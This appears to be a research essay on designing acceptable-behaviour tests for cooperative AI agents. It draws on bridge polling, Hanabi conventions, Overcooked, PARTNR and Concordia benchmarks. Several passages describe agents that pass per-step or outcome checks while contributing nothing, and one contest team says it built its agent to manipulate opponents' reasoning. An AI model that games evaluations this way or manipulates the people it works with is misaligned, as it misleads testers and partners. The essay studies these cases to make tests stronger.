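
*Advice to Appeals Committees and Tournament Directors* (2023), an English guide, quotes the official definition. An action counts only if a "significant proportion" of comparable players using the partnership's methods would seriously consider it, and "some" of them might choose it.

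The law gives no figures. In the English guidance, "a significant proportion" means at least one player in five, and "some" means more than an isolated exception. Other countries may use different figures, since the WBF's *Commentary on the 2017 Laws of Duplicate Bridge* (2019) allows that regions may interpret some laws differently.

Suppose a player bids after their partner's long pause, and the tournament director asks ten comparable players what they would have done. If six would bid and four would pass, passing was a logical alternative, so the player should not have bid if the pause clearly suggested bidding. If all ten would bid and only one considered passing, passing was not a logical alternative and the bid was allowed.

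Under the guidance, the director polls players by giving them the same bidding sequence and methods without mentioning the pause. The players first say what they would do, then what else they considered. This avoids the hindsight in the driving ratings, because the players judge the decision without knowing how it turned out or why the director is asking.

The definition also limits who may judge. An expert's view is weak evidence of what a beginner would consider, and a player who uses other methods may misread the bids. Someone testing a cooperative agent could likewise choose judges at the skill level expected of the agent, teach them its team's conventions, and show them only what the agent could see.

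The bridge rule identifies actions that players might plausibly choose, which need not be good ones. For example, four players in ten may choose a bid that usually loses points. Directors can accept this because they only need to know whether the player had a real choice, but a tester who wants to know whether an agent acts well needs a stricter standard.

It is also unclear which class of players an AI agent belongs to. If it is much stronger than the judges, they may never consider some of its best actions. If the judges are similar AI agents, they may share its mistakes. For an agent that will work with people, experienced members of the teams it will join seem to be the best judges, because they know what their teammates expect.

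### When judges disagree

Bridge directors can ask only a few players, so their polls are noisy. If exactly 20% of a player's peers would consider an action and the director asks five of them at random, there is a 33% chance that none will mention it ($0.8^5\approx0.33$). With ten players the chance is 11%, and with twenty about 1%. A poll can also overstate support for an action. If only 10% of peers would consider it, at least one player in a poll of five will mention it 41% of the time, which is enough to reach the one-in-five threshold.

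Xu and colleagues don't report how many raters scored each driving scene or how often they agreed. A reader therefore can't tell whether all the raters found a path rated 7 slightly flawed or whether they disagreed about it. If five raters give a path 10 points and five give it 2, the average is 6, the same as if all ten give it 6. Reporting the individual ratings would distinguish these cases.

When judges disagree about which actions are reasonable, the tester's response should depend on the cause. If some judges were careless or missed something, adding judges and taking a majority vote will help. If the judges have different tastes, and each would be content to work with an agent that chose the other option, the tester should accept both. If some judges think an action is dangerous, the tester should find out why before counting votes, because those judges may have noticed something the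 others missed.

Answers from judges who follow different conventions need to be scored separately. Suppose a team needs one onion and one dish. Half of the judges come from kitchens where the agent always brings the onion and the partner brings the dish, and the other half come from kitchens where the roles are reversed. Each judge accepts only the familiar arrangement. If the tester asks about the agent and the partner one at a time, and counts an action as reasonable when half of the judges accept it, then bringing either object counts as reasonable for both of them. The test would therefore accept a team in which both bring a dish, even though every judge would reject it.

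One solution is to ask judges about pairs of actions, which gives the joint acceptable set $G(h)$ directly. This takes more work, because each cook in Overcooked has six possible actions, so judges would have to consider 36 pairs instead of 12 single actions. If each cook instead chooses between two tasks, such as "fetch an onion" and "fetch a dish", there are only four pairs.

Even with pairs, the tester shouldn't pool the two groups of judges. If each pair needs approval from half the judges, both conventions pass, but an agent that follows one will clash with a partner who follows the other. The tester should keep a separate set for each convention and use the set that matches the partner's convention, provided the agent can know which convention that is.

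### Hints in Hanabi

In Hanabi, a card game in which players see every hand except their own, whether a play is sensible or reckless can depend on the players' conventions. The players work together to build a stack for each of five colours, in order from 1 to 5. To give a hint, a player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. The third wrong play ends the game.

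Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, calculate the risk of a play from the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. In their example, a player knows that a card is red or blue and has a number from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only the red 2 and the blue 4 would fit. Eight unseen cards match the hints: two copies of the blue 4 and one each of the red 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the blue 2 and 5. Three of the eight would fit, so the play fails with probability

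$$1-\tfrac38=\tfrac58$$

A judge who takes hints literally will see this move as a bad gamble, but a judge whose group usually gives hints about cards that are ready to play may see it as the obvious choice.

Fukushima and colleagues define the convention gap as the average literal risk of the cards played minus the share that failed. In 425 games from hanab.live, a website where people play Hanabi, the gap was 26.2 percentage points. The cards people chose failed 5.3% of the time, while always playing the card with the lowest literal risk would have failed 15.6% of the time. A test that accepted only the card with the lowest literal risk would therefore reject many good plays.

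Fukushima and colleagues acknowledge that the gap doesn't prove that players share a convention. A partner who simply tends to give hints about playable cards also creates a gap. The site's community publishes and teaches a system of conventions, so these games don't represent casual players.

How much risk is reasonable can depend on the partner. Fukushima and colleagues analysed games between people and three AI agents, two of which choose hints by reasoning about intentions. The third, Outer, doesn't. The cards people played had a similar literal risk with all three agents, between 38% and 41%, but the share that failed ranged from 14.4% with one of the first two to 34.4% with Outer. A judge used to the more cooperative partners might approve a play that fails about a third of the time with Outer.

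Some conventions are unfamiliar even to very strong players. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) compares how people and agents use hints about one card to signal that the partner should play a different one. The agents come from off-belief learning, a method that produces them in levels. Agents at the first level take past actions literally, and those at each later level read more into them. For cards played straight after a colour hint about another card, the convention gap was 61 points for people and 14 for the level 5 agents.

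Yet the level 5 agent averaged 24.16 points out of 25 when playing with a copy of itself, compared with 18.52 in the human games. A judge from the website might still fail it for missing an ordinary signal.

### Trained stand-ins for human players

Asking people to judge or play thousands of games is expensive. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to stand in for human Hanabi players. They used 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, all following the H-Group conventions that the community teaches.

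They first trained a model to copy the recorded moves. These copies often failed in unfamiliar situations. When two-player copies played with themselves, 11% to 18% of games ended with a score of zero, and with three players the figure was 66% to 76%. The next step was to improve the copies by self-play while penalising them for drifting away from human play. In simplified form, training minimises

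$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{game}}(\sigma)+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\sigma_{\text{copy}}\,\|\,\sigma)$$

where $L_{\text{game}}$ is lower when the policy $\sigma$ plays better, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far its action probabilities are from those of the original copy, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The finished stand-ins scored zero in fewer than 0.4% of games.

To check that their models still played like people, Dizdarević and colleagues had them predict moves in human games they hadn't seen. In two-player games, the models' first choice matched the human move 63% of the time, and their top four choices included it 95% of the time. In three-player games, the first choice matched 43% to 44% of the time. Some misses are the models' errors, but Dizdarević and colleagues point out that several human-like moves are often available. A test that accepted only the most likely human move would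 therefore reject many moves that people make.

In the challenge, each agent plays 1,000 games with the stand-ins. It can also take a separate test of how well it predicts human moves, where a lower loss is better. These are some of the two-player results:

| Agent | Average points with stand-ins | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| The stand-ins themselves | 22.76 | 0.54 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 1.33 |
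| Best response to a copy of human play | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 7.81 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 12.60 |
| Copy of human play | 2.12 | 0.86 |

Apart from the stand-ins, the copy of human play predicted human moves best, but it scored only 2.12 points. It had learned from only the small set of games released to entrants. The best response to such a copy predicted human moves very poorly but scored 19.41. An agent can therefore work well with human-like partners without playing as they would. A tester who asks whether a person would have made the same move will reject some of the agent's useful moves. The tester could accept those moves by asking instead whether an experienced partner would be happy with them.

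The stand-ins represent one community. Dizdarević and colleagues reply that the recorded games contain a variety of styles, because the H-Group conventions are a large collection of techniques that players combine in different ways. That is a fair point about variety within the community, but it doesn't address people who learned the game elsewhere.

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) shows how much the choice of partner can matter. Off-belief learning agents averaged 19.70 points with the challenge's stand-in and 5.19 with another bot, Will-Hanabi. Both bots are competent, scoring 23.80 and 21.05 with copies of themselves. An agent in the same experiment that used level 1 of the H-Group conventions scored about the same with both, at 13.51 and 12.79. The off-belief learning agents would therefore look much better than this agent in a test that used only the stand-in, and much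 worse in one that used only Will-Hanabi.

Dizdarević and colleagues did not test the stand-ins in games with real people, leaving that to future work. For now, the evidence that the stand-ins are good substitutes comes from recorded moves and general measures of style, such as how often the stand-ins give hints.

People who play with an agent can also judge it. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops questionnaires for this purpose, drawing on three studies with 409 participants. In one of the studies, 94 people played two rounds of Hanabi with another person and two with each of two AI agents. These ratings cover things that game scores don't. Fukushima and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Siu and colleagues in which people preferred rule-based Hanabi agents to trained ones, although the agents' scores were similar. But testers can't tell from a rating of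 a whole game which actions the partner found unreasonable.

### Shared blind spots and unfamiliar actions

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of five judges misreads a scene 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. If all the judges misread the same 20% of scenes, for example because a hazard is hard to see on camera, the majority is wrong 20% of the time however many judges there are.

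Comparing the judges' verdicts with outcomes is one way to find mistakes the judges share. In the supplement to the published version of the Waymo paper, *WOD-E2E* (2026), the researchers ran scored paths in a simulator where other road users could react, then identified the best path by collisions, progress and similar measures. The path with the best RFS matched the simulator's best path 82% of the time, compared with 51% for distance error. This is good evidence that the ratings reflect more than the raters' shared taste, and it partly answers the objection that the recorded traffic doesn't react. It is weaker evidence about dangers that the simulator also leaves out. The 18% of cases in which RFS and the simulator disagree would be worth showing to new raters, since either the ratings or the simulator's measures could be wrong.

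A good action may also be missing from the list because nobody thought of it. Keskar and colleagues criticise RFS for being subjective and for using only three paths, which they say can't cover all the feasible decisions. The raters also choose from paths that a prediction model generated, so they can't approve a manoeuvre that the model didn't generate.

A scene can have far more than three acceptable paths. Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, searched for alternatives to the human driver's path in another set of recordings. They kept only paths that passed strict simulated checks on collisions, road boundaries, comfort and other measures, and that differed from each other by at least 25 centimetres on average. This left 2.61 million paths across 95,998 scenes, about 27 per scene. Many are probably small variations that would fall within the tolerance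 of a single rated path. The search also worked by smoothly bending the human path, so it could miss a completely different manoeuvre.

The minimum score of 4 limits the penalty for an unfamiliar path, but a good manoeuvre and a bad one get the same score if both are far from the rated paths. It would be better to show judges what the agent did, as a bridge director does when asking about a particular bid. Doing this for all 1,505 recordings in Waymo's hidden test would be expensive for every new model. Judges could instead review only the paths far from all three rated ones, and add any good ones to the list for later models.

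## Writing the acceptable set as sequences or conditions

Whether testers calculate payoffs or ask people, they have to write the result in a form that a program can check. They can list the action sequences that count as good, state conditions that the world must meet, or sort the possible strategies into cooperative and uncooperative ones before anyone plays. Researchers have built a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing agents, around each of these methods.

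### Listed sequences

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Collab-Overcooked*, wrote out sequences by hand for 30 cooking tasks. Language models control two cooks, Alice and Bob, who work in separate halves of the Overcooked kitchen joined only by a shared counter. Alice has the ingredients, dishes, chopping board and blender, while Bob has the oven, the pot and the place to serve. Only one cook knows the recipe, so they have to talk as well as pass things across. Across six levels of difficulty, the number of actions one cook must take for the other rises from 2 to 17. The cooks have 1.5 times the shortest possible time to finish each task.

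Each task has one or more reference sequences, which give the actions of both cooks. For baked pumpkin soup there is only one. Alice's part is:

1. Pick up a pumpkin.
2. Put it on the chopping board.
3. Cut it.
4. Pick up the slices.
5. Put them on the counter.
6. Pick up a dish.
7. Put it on the counter.

Bob bakes the slices, boils them, fills the dish and serves it.

Sun and colleagues compare each cook's actions with the references using a Trajectory Efficiency Score (TES). If the cook has taken $n$ actions, reference $j$ has $m_j$ actions, and the cook has matched $D_j$ of them, then

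$$TES=\max_j\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,D_j}{m_j+\beta^2 n}$$

The constant $\beta$, set to 0.95, controls the penalty for extra actions. To find $D_j$, the program searches the cook's actions for the first action in the reference, then for the second one after it, and so on until it can't find the next. Extra actions in between don't stop the count.

Here are four possible runs by Alice, with $m=7$ and $\beta^2=0.9025$:

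| What Alice does | Matched | Taken | Calculation | TES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the reference | 7 | 7 | $13.32/13.32$ | 1.00 |
| Adds one useless action | 7 | 8 | $13.32/14.22$ | 0.94 |
| Brings the dish first, then the slices | 5 | 7 | $9.51/13.32$ | 0.71 |
| Brings the slices but never a dish | 5 | 5 | $9.51/11.51$ | 0.83 |

The last two scores are the wrong way round, because the run without a dish scores higher than the run where the dish comes first. Bob can't serve anything without a dish. If the counter has room for both things, bringing the dish first delays the soup a little, but he can still serve it.

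Sun and colleagues say the pumpkin soup has only one route to completion. They probably mean one fastest route, since they wanted references with the fewest actions and the most parallel work, and the recipe doesn't prevent Alice from starting with the dish.

An equally good order that isn't listed can lose even more. Suppose Alice has to pass Bob an onion, a carrot and a dish, each of which takes two actions, and it doesn't matter which vegetable comes first. The only reference starts with the onion, but Alice starts with the carrot. The program finds the onion but no carrot after it, so it counts 2 of the 6 actions and gives a score of 0.33. If Alice had passed the onion and then stopped, she would have scored 0.49.

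Counting from the start of the reference can avoid giving credit for a wrong action. In an example by Sun and colleagues, a cook should chop some tofu and put it on the counter, but chops the tofu and then puts an egg on the counter instead. ROUGE-L, a common overlap measure that can skip parts of the reference, counts the last action as a match and gives 0.8, whereas TES gives 0.6. But the egg matches only because the action is recorded as "place object on counter", without the object's name. If the record named the object, ROUGE-L would also give 0.6, and it would give the cook who started with the carrot 0.67 instead of 0.33.

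The other remedy is to list more references and use the best match, which Sun and colleagues do for tasks where they saw that the order could vary. The number of references grows quickly with the number of ingredients. Three ingredients can cross the counter in 6 orders and five in 120, even if the cook always finishes one before starting the next. Sun and colleagues believe their tasks are simple enough to list every good sequence, but acknowledge that in a more complicated environment a tester could list only some representative ones, which would bias the scores.

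A further problem comes from having two cooks. The team's score, called progress completeness, is the average of the two cooks' TES. As the formulas are written, the program picks the best reference for each cook separately, so the cooks can match different references. In the divided kitchen this does little harm, because Bob can only use what Alice has passed him. In an ordinary kitchen it would bring back the problem of actions that are right alone but wrong together. Suppose one reference has Alice fetching an onion and Bob a dish, and another has them the other way round. If both fetch a dish, each matches one of the references perfectly and the team scores 1. The tester can avoid this by averaging before choosing the reference:

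$$\max_j\ \tfrac12\left[TES_j(\text{Alice})+TES_j(\text{Bob})\right]$$

Here $TES_j$ is the score against reference $j$ alone. Two cooks who both fetch a dish now score 0.5.

### Requests for help and responses to them

The cooks ask each other for help in a fixed format that names the action they want. To judge a request, the program adds the requested action $a$ to the partner's history $h$ and checks whether the partner's score would rise:

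$$ITES(a,h)=TES(h\cup a)-TES(h)$$

A request counts as correct if this difference is positive. The program scores the partner's response the same way. Initiating capability is the share of necessary exchanges in which the request was correct, and responding capability is the share in which the response was correct.

Suppose Alice has just cut the pumpkin. She has matched three of seven actions, and her TES is 0.59. If Bob asks her to pick up the slices, her score would rise to 0.72, so the request is correct. If he asks her to pick up a dish, the score would fall to 0.54, so the request is wrong, and Sun and colleagues would call it premature.

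Alice's response is wrong too if she picks up the dish as Bob asked, but correct if she ignores him and picks up the slices. This makes sense if a good partner should notice a bad request, but it means responding capability doesn't measure how well a cook follows requests. Responding capability also depends on the quality of the requests. Sun and colleagues found that responses were more often correct when the requests were correct, which could reflect the responder's skill, the requester's, or both.

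They tested ten language models and ran each task ten times. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed and the progress completeness for two of the strongest models.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, completed | 94 | 86 | 68 | 34 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-4o, progress | 86 | 85 | 77 | 44 | 29 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V3, completed | 88 | 76 | 56 | 22 | 4 | 6 |
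| DeepSeek-V3, progress | 78 | 72 | 67 | 50 | 30 | 33 |

These models date from early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Ten people working in pairs scored almost perfectly at every level.

At level 4, GPT-4o completed more tasks than DeepSeek-V3 but had a lower average progress score, so DeepSeek-V3 must have got further in the tasks it failed. At level 1, GPT-4o's progress score is lower than its completion rate, so some of its completed runs lost points. Those runs may have lost points for wasted actions or for following a sensible order that nobody had listed, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

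Most of the larger models were better at responding than at asking. Their requests got worse as a task went on, because they asked for things too early or for things they already had. When Sun and colleagues rearranged the recipe to put the cook's next step first, most of the decline disappeared. The models seem to have been losing their place in the recipe, which would also be a problem for a cook working alone.

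*DuoCook* (Jiao, Regmi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a related game without listing any sequences. A team earns points whenever it delivers a dish that matches a waiting order, however it made the dish. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 35% of the orders across 20 kitchens, compared with 21% for a hand-written program that knew where everything was. The model had to find most things in a picture of the kitchen, so a missed order could be a failure of vision, planning or coordination. The same model also controlled both cooks, so the game doesn't test how an agent copes with a partner who thinks differently.

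### Conditions instead of sequences

A tester can write down only the ordering requirements that matter and leave the rest of the order open. In the version of Overcooked used in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, players can assemble a dish in several ways, but they always have to chop before they plate, so this one condition covers them all.

*PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) sets conditions for 100,000 household tasks in which a person and a robot share a job, such as tidying a room, in a simulated house. Each task has its own evaluation function, a short program that reads the record of the whole simulation and calculates the proportion of requirements the team met. The team passes if it met all of them.

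An evaluation function has up to three parts. Propositions are statements about the world, such as "the cup is on the table". Dependencies control when the program checks a proposition. Constraints limit how the team may satisfy the propositions, for example by setting their order or requiring the team to use the same cup throughout.

In one of the tasks, the team has to put two toys in a toy box and then "set the plants on the shelf next to each other". The room has two shelves, and the instruction doesn't specify which one it means. The evaluation function looks like this in plain words:

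| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Proposition 0 | The toy fire truck is in the toy box |
| Proposition 1 | The toy food is in the toy box |
| Proposition 2 | The first plant is on shelf A or shelf B |
| Proposition 3 | The second plant is on shelf A or shelf B |
| Proposition 4 | The plants are next to each other |
| Dependency | Check proposition 4 only while 2 and 3 are true |
| Order constraint | 0 and 1 must become true before 2, 3 and 4 |
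| Final constraint | All five must be true at the end |

The words "shelf A or shelf B" handle the ambiguity, since a function that named only shelf A would fail every team that chose shelf B. The dependency is needed because the plants might start side by side on the floor. Proposition 4 would then be true before anyone had touched the toys, and the team would break the order constraint without doing anything.

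If both plants go on the same shelf, these few lines cover 128 ways of doing the job. There are 4 possible orders (either toy first, then either plant first), 2 shelves, and 16 ways to divide four objects between the person and the robot. A list of sequences would need an entry for each, and more if the route or the exact timing mattered.

The function may also accept a placement that the instruction excludes. It allows each plant to be on either shelf, and "next to" means at overlapping heights and no more than 50 centimetres apart. If the two shelves stand side by side, the team could put one plant on each and pass. Chang and colleagues have a constraint that would require both plants to be on the same shelf, but they don't use it here.

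Under the order constraint, a team can fail for working in parallel. If the robot puts a plant on the shelf while the person is still carrying a toy to the box, the team fails, although the room would end up looking the same. Failing the team is defensible here because the instruction specifies that order, but it would be a false failure if the speaker had only been listing the jobs as they came to mind.

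Conditions can also describe which actions fit together. In *PARTNR*, Chang and colleagues include a constraint that requires different objects to satisfy two propositions. For two cooks who need one onion and one dish, a tester could write "cook 1 fetches an onion or a dish", "cook 2 fetches an onion or a dish" and "they fetch different things". These conditions accept the two good pairs of actions and reject the two clashes. The propositions in *PARTNR* don't record who did what, so the tester would have to add that information.

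### Evaluation functions written by a language model

Chang and colleagues needed 100,000 of these functions, too many to write by hand, so they had a language model write them. When people checked the functions, only half were correct. The researchers then corrected the functions for 1,000 tasks by hand. For each new task, they showed the model the corrected function for the similar task that the new one was based on, and accuracy rose to 92%.

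The instructions, which a language model also wrote, were about 90% accurate. Some involved objects that didn't exist in the house, or moving a laptop to the room it was already in. About 83% of the tasks had both a sound instruction and a correct function, which leaves roughly 17,000 faulty tasks in the full collection. People checked all 2,000 tasks in the validation and test sets, so most of the faults are in the training tasks.

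In samples of 100, the functions were correct for 97% of tasks without special requirements but only 85% of tasks about where objects are relative to each other. The model often got the order constraints wrong, for instance by applying "next to each other" to the wrong stage of a two-stage task.

Some mistakes make a function too strict. For the instruction "Move the electronic cable to the bedroom", the model wrote a function that required the cable to be on the bed, which would fail a team that put it on a bedside table. Chang and colleagues say the model tends to write one solution instead of the whole range. Other mistakes make a function too lenient. If the instruction is to return the plates to the kitchen first and then tidy the living room, a function without an order constraint passes a team that tidies the living room first.

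As a further check, the researchers removed tasks that people couldn't complete in six attempts. This finds functions that nobody can satisfy, but not ones that are too lenient, because people complete those without difficulty. It can also miss functions that are too strict, because the program told participants what had gone wrong after a failed attempt. Someone who had put the cable on the bedside table could move it to the bed next time.

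### Passing without helping

The conditions in *PARTNR* apply to the state of the house, regardless of who did the work, so a robot that does nothing passes if its partner finishes the job alone.

Chang and colleagues tested how much this matters with 129 people, who did the tasks alone, with another person, or with a robot controlled by a language model. One robot used a large model with written instructions. The other used a much smaller model trained on successful runs. The smaller model took about half a second to plan each step, compared with about four and a half seconds for the large one.

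| Team | Validation tasks passed | Steps | Test tasks passed | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 93% | 3,047 | 89% | 3,938 |
| Two people | 93% | 2,370 | 85% | 2,668 |
| Person and large-model robot | 91% | 4,268 | 87% | 4,080 |
| Person and small-model robot | 92% | 3,443 | 87% | 3,403 |

On the validation tasks, all four kinds of team passed about equally often. But people needed 40% more steps with the large-model robot than alone, and 13% more with the small-model robot. The robots did only 16% and 26% of the subtasks, respectively. Chang and colleagues attribute the high pass rates to people's ability to adapt to the robots' mistakes.

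They write that the test tasks showed the same effect, but their figures only partly support this. With the small-model robot, people needed 14% fewer steps than alone. With the large-model robot they needed 4% more, a difference about as large as its standard error. Both robots passed 87% of the tasks, even though only one reduced the number of steps people needed.

The pass rates also overstate how often teams would pass on a single try, because each team had up to three tries at a task and the researchers kept the best one. If the tries were independent and equally hard, a team that passed 59% of the time on a single try would pass 93% of the time with three. This calculation is only a rough guide, because people also learned from the feedback between tries.

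Simulations without people gave a similar result. Two language-model agents planning separately passed 73% of the validation tasks, the same share as one agent working alone, but they took 3,295 steps compared with the single agent's 2,519. In their successful runs, about 21% of their actions made no progress, compared with 5% for the single agent. Some of those actions repeated or undid what the other agent had done.

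A tester can find out whether an agent helps by giving the same partner similar tasks without the agent and comparing the times. Chang and colleagues recommend combining their conditions with measures of time or steps for this reason. Sun and colleagues instead use a divided kitchen in which one cook can't complete any task alone. An idle agent then fails, but the tester no longer learns whether the agent can tell when its help is unnecessary.

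### Strategies sorted in advance

Some interactions are too open-ended for either method. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, study text-only games. Language models play characters who can say or try anything, and another language model, the game master, decides what happens. Workers decide whether to strike, friends choose a pub, merchants haggle over fruit, villages negotiate an alliance, and reality show contestants play a series of small strategic games. The players' goals overlap only partly, so the games aren't strictly cooperative, but a tester could use the same method for tasks that are.

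Before anyone plays, the designers divide the players' joint strategies into a cooperative set and a non-cooperative set. An agent's score is the share of players who take part in a cooperative strategy. If $c$ of the $n$ players do so, the score is

$$s=\frac{c}{n}$$

The agent under test plays both resident and visitor games. In a resident game, copies of it make up the majority, and the other players follow strategies the designers chose. In a visitor game, the agent is in the minority.

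Suppose five workers would all gain from a strike, and the designers count striking as cooperative. An agent that refuses to strike scores 0.8 as a visitor among four committed strikers, because the other four still count as cooperating. It scores 0.2 in a resident game with four copies of the agent and one committed striker. An agent that always strikes scores 1 in both games. Refusing lowers the score by 0.2 in the first game and 0.8 in the second, so scores are comparable only between agents that played in the same groups.

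The designer also has to decide how to classify cooperation that achieves nothing. If the other four workers never strike, a lone striker loses a day's pay and the boss has no reason to raise wages. A designer who sorts single actions would probably still count striking as cooperative, but sorting joint strategies makes it possible to exclude this case. Joint strategies are even more necessary in the pub game, because the right pub depends on where the friends are going. "Everyone goes to the first pub" and "everyone goes to the second" both belong in the cooperative set, and the set changes if one pub closes unexpectedly, as can happen in the game.

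Smith and colleagues describe this score as an ideal. In the contest they ran in 2024, a language model instead scored each player on its own results, and they rescaled the scores so that 0 was the worst possible result and 1 the best. They argue that this still measures cooperation, because they designed most of the games so that players do well only by finding gains for everyone. The 25 teams' agents averaged 0.426, which is an average of individual results and not the share of players that cooperated. All the agents ran on Gemma 2, a small model from 2024, so their average is weak evidence of what current models would do.

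In haggling, an agent can get a better result without being more cooperative. Suppose a seller paid 2 coins for some fruit that the buyer can resell for 5. Any price between 2 and 5 leaves both better off, and together they gain 3 coins. A seller who gets 4.50 gains 2.50 coins, while one who gets 3 gains only 1, but the first hasn't cooperated any more than the second. Some contestants complained that the measures didn't always match their intuitive idea of cooperation, and one team said it had built its agent to manipulate its opponents' reasoning.

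### What each method costs and misses

The three methods fail in different places.

| | Listed sequences | Conditions | Sorted strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing cost | Grows with the number of good orders | One function per task, which a language model can draft | One division per game, but the designers have to build the game around it |
| Good behaviour left out | Any order that nobody listed | Solutions that a narrow condition excludes | Strategies the designers didn't foresee |
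| Bad behaviour let in | Combinations of two different plans | An idle or obstructive agent with a capable partner | Cooperation that achieves nothing |
| What it judges | How closely each player follows a plan | The outcome | How many players cooperate |

For a kitchen test like the one Knott and colleagues proposed, conditions seem best. The tester can state that the soup must be served by a certain step and let the cooks decide how. A missing alternative is also easier to add, since putting "or shelf B" in a proposition takes a few words, while adding it to a list means writing new sequences for every order. Sequences are still useful when the procedure itself matters, or when the tester wants to know at which step a run failed. Sorting strategies in advance works best for games that centre on a simple choice, such as whether to strike.

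Conditions only check the outcome, so a tester who also wants to assess the collaboration needs another measure. *CollabBench* (2026) has a language model read the record of an Overcooked game three steps at a time and look for flaws, such as a player acting against its own stated plan. The model rates each flaw from 1 (minor mismatch) to 5 (severe violation). This method can find a confused player in a team that scores well, which a condition about delivered soups would miss.

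But the judge also works from written rules, which can be too strict in the same way as a machine-written function. One rule in *CollabBench* is to avoid picking up a dish before the soup is ready. That is good advice while the pot still needs onions, because a cook holding a dish can't carry an onion. Once the soup is cooking, though, a cook with nothing else to do should fetch the dish. A judge applying the rule literally would mark this as a flaw. The rule needs a condition about how many onions are in the pot.

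## Checking behaviour over a whole interaction

Once the tester has written down the acceptable behaviours, a program has to detect them in the agent's actions. The simplest program checks each step as it happens, but an agent can pass every check and still achieve nothing.

Suppose the pot in Cramped Room needs an onion and the team will soon need a dish. An agent with empty hands is standing on the upper left square, next to the onions. It steps down to the square next to the dishes, as if to fetch a dish, then steps back up, as if to fetch an onion. It can repeat this for all 400 steps of the game without picking anything up, even though each step is reasonable on its own.

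Calculating payoffs doesn't solve this if the tester applies the margin to one step at a time. With a known partner, the team's expected loss over the game is the sum of the amounts by which each action falls short of the best one:

$$\max_{\sigma}J(\sigma,\sigma_2)-J(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left(\max_a Q(h_t,a;\sigma_2)-Q(h_t,a_{1,t};\sigma_2)\right)\right]$$

If the tester allows a loss of half a point per step, an agent can pass the check 400 times and still lose the team up to 200 points. Applying the margin to the running total of losses would catch this.

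### Deadlines, commitment and outcomes

The easiest remedy is to set a deadline, so that the agent passes only if it picks up an onion or a dish within a certain number of steps. From any square in Cramped Room, an agent with a clear path needs at most three steps to pick up an onion and four to pick up a dish. A deadline of ten steps leaves time for a collision and a change of plan.

Some indecisive agents will still pass. Suppose an agent stands five steps from the onions and five from the dishes, in opposite directions, and tosses a coin before every step to choose its direction. A random walk to one of two goals $n$ steps away takes $n^2$ steps on average, so this agent needs an average of 25 steps instead of the five it would take by walking straight to either one. With a ten-step deadline, it would fail 78% of the time and pass 22% of the time.

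The tester could also require commitment, meaning that once the agent takes a step that serves only one errand, its later steps must serve the same errand. Knott and colleagues built a planner that keeps its current goal at each step with a probability the designer chooses. If that probability is zero, it plans afresh at every step. A strict commitment rule would fail an agent for turning back after its partner takes the dish, so the tester has to excuse changes that respond to the partner.

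Finally, the tester can judge the whole run. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025), the pass criterion is a function that takes the complete record of a run and returns pass or fail. The table compares the methods when the partner fetches one dish and then waits by the pot.

| What the agent does | Each step is acceptable | Picks something up in time | Sticks to its first errand | Team serves the soup in time |
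|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps back and forth all game | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hesitates for four steps, then brings an onion | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Starts for a dish, sees the partner take one and brings an onion | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Fetches a second dish and waits | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Only the last column has a sensible verdict in every row. But as in *PARTNR*, a useless agent can pass if its partner does all the work, so the tester should check the outcome and also require the agent to contribute by a deadline.

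In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) make a similar case for agents built on language models. Many of these agents' failures show only in the full record of reasoning, tool use and observations. The researchers say that defining an acceptable record is still an open problem.

### Strategies that permit several actions

Engineers who design automatic controllers also want to permit several actions without losing a guarantee about the result. Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) study multi-strategies in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*. A multi-strategy $\theta$ gives a set of permitted actions $\theta(s)$ for each state $s$, and a policy complies with it if it chooses only from those sets. The multi-strategy is sound for a requirement if every compliant policy satisfies the requirement.

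In their example, a robot crosses a two-by-two grid from the north-west corner to the south-east corner and must arrive in at most five moves on average. Another robot may get in its way when it moves east. Going south first takes 3.5 moves on average and going east first takes 5, so a sound multi-strategy can permit both. The example's multi-strategy forbids only one move, going north again after going south.

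Dräger and colleagues attach a penalty to each forbidden action and look for the sound multi-strategy with the lowest total penalty. This is close to what a tester wants, because soundness rules out false passes and the penalty measures how much behaviour the test might wrongly fail.

Their guarantee has to hold whatever the other player does. No agent can meet it in Forced Coordination, where an idle partner makes success impossible. A kitchen tester would have to state which partners the guarantee covers, as Qi and colleagues do by assuming a willing partner.

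Dräger and colleagues also describe a simpler version of the agent that steps back and forth. It can stay where it is and earn nothing, or leave and earn one point. Both actions are optimal under the margin rule, even with a margin of zero, because staying loses no reward as long as the agent leaves later. Yet a multi-strategy that always permits both is not sound, because a policy that follows it can stay forever.

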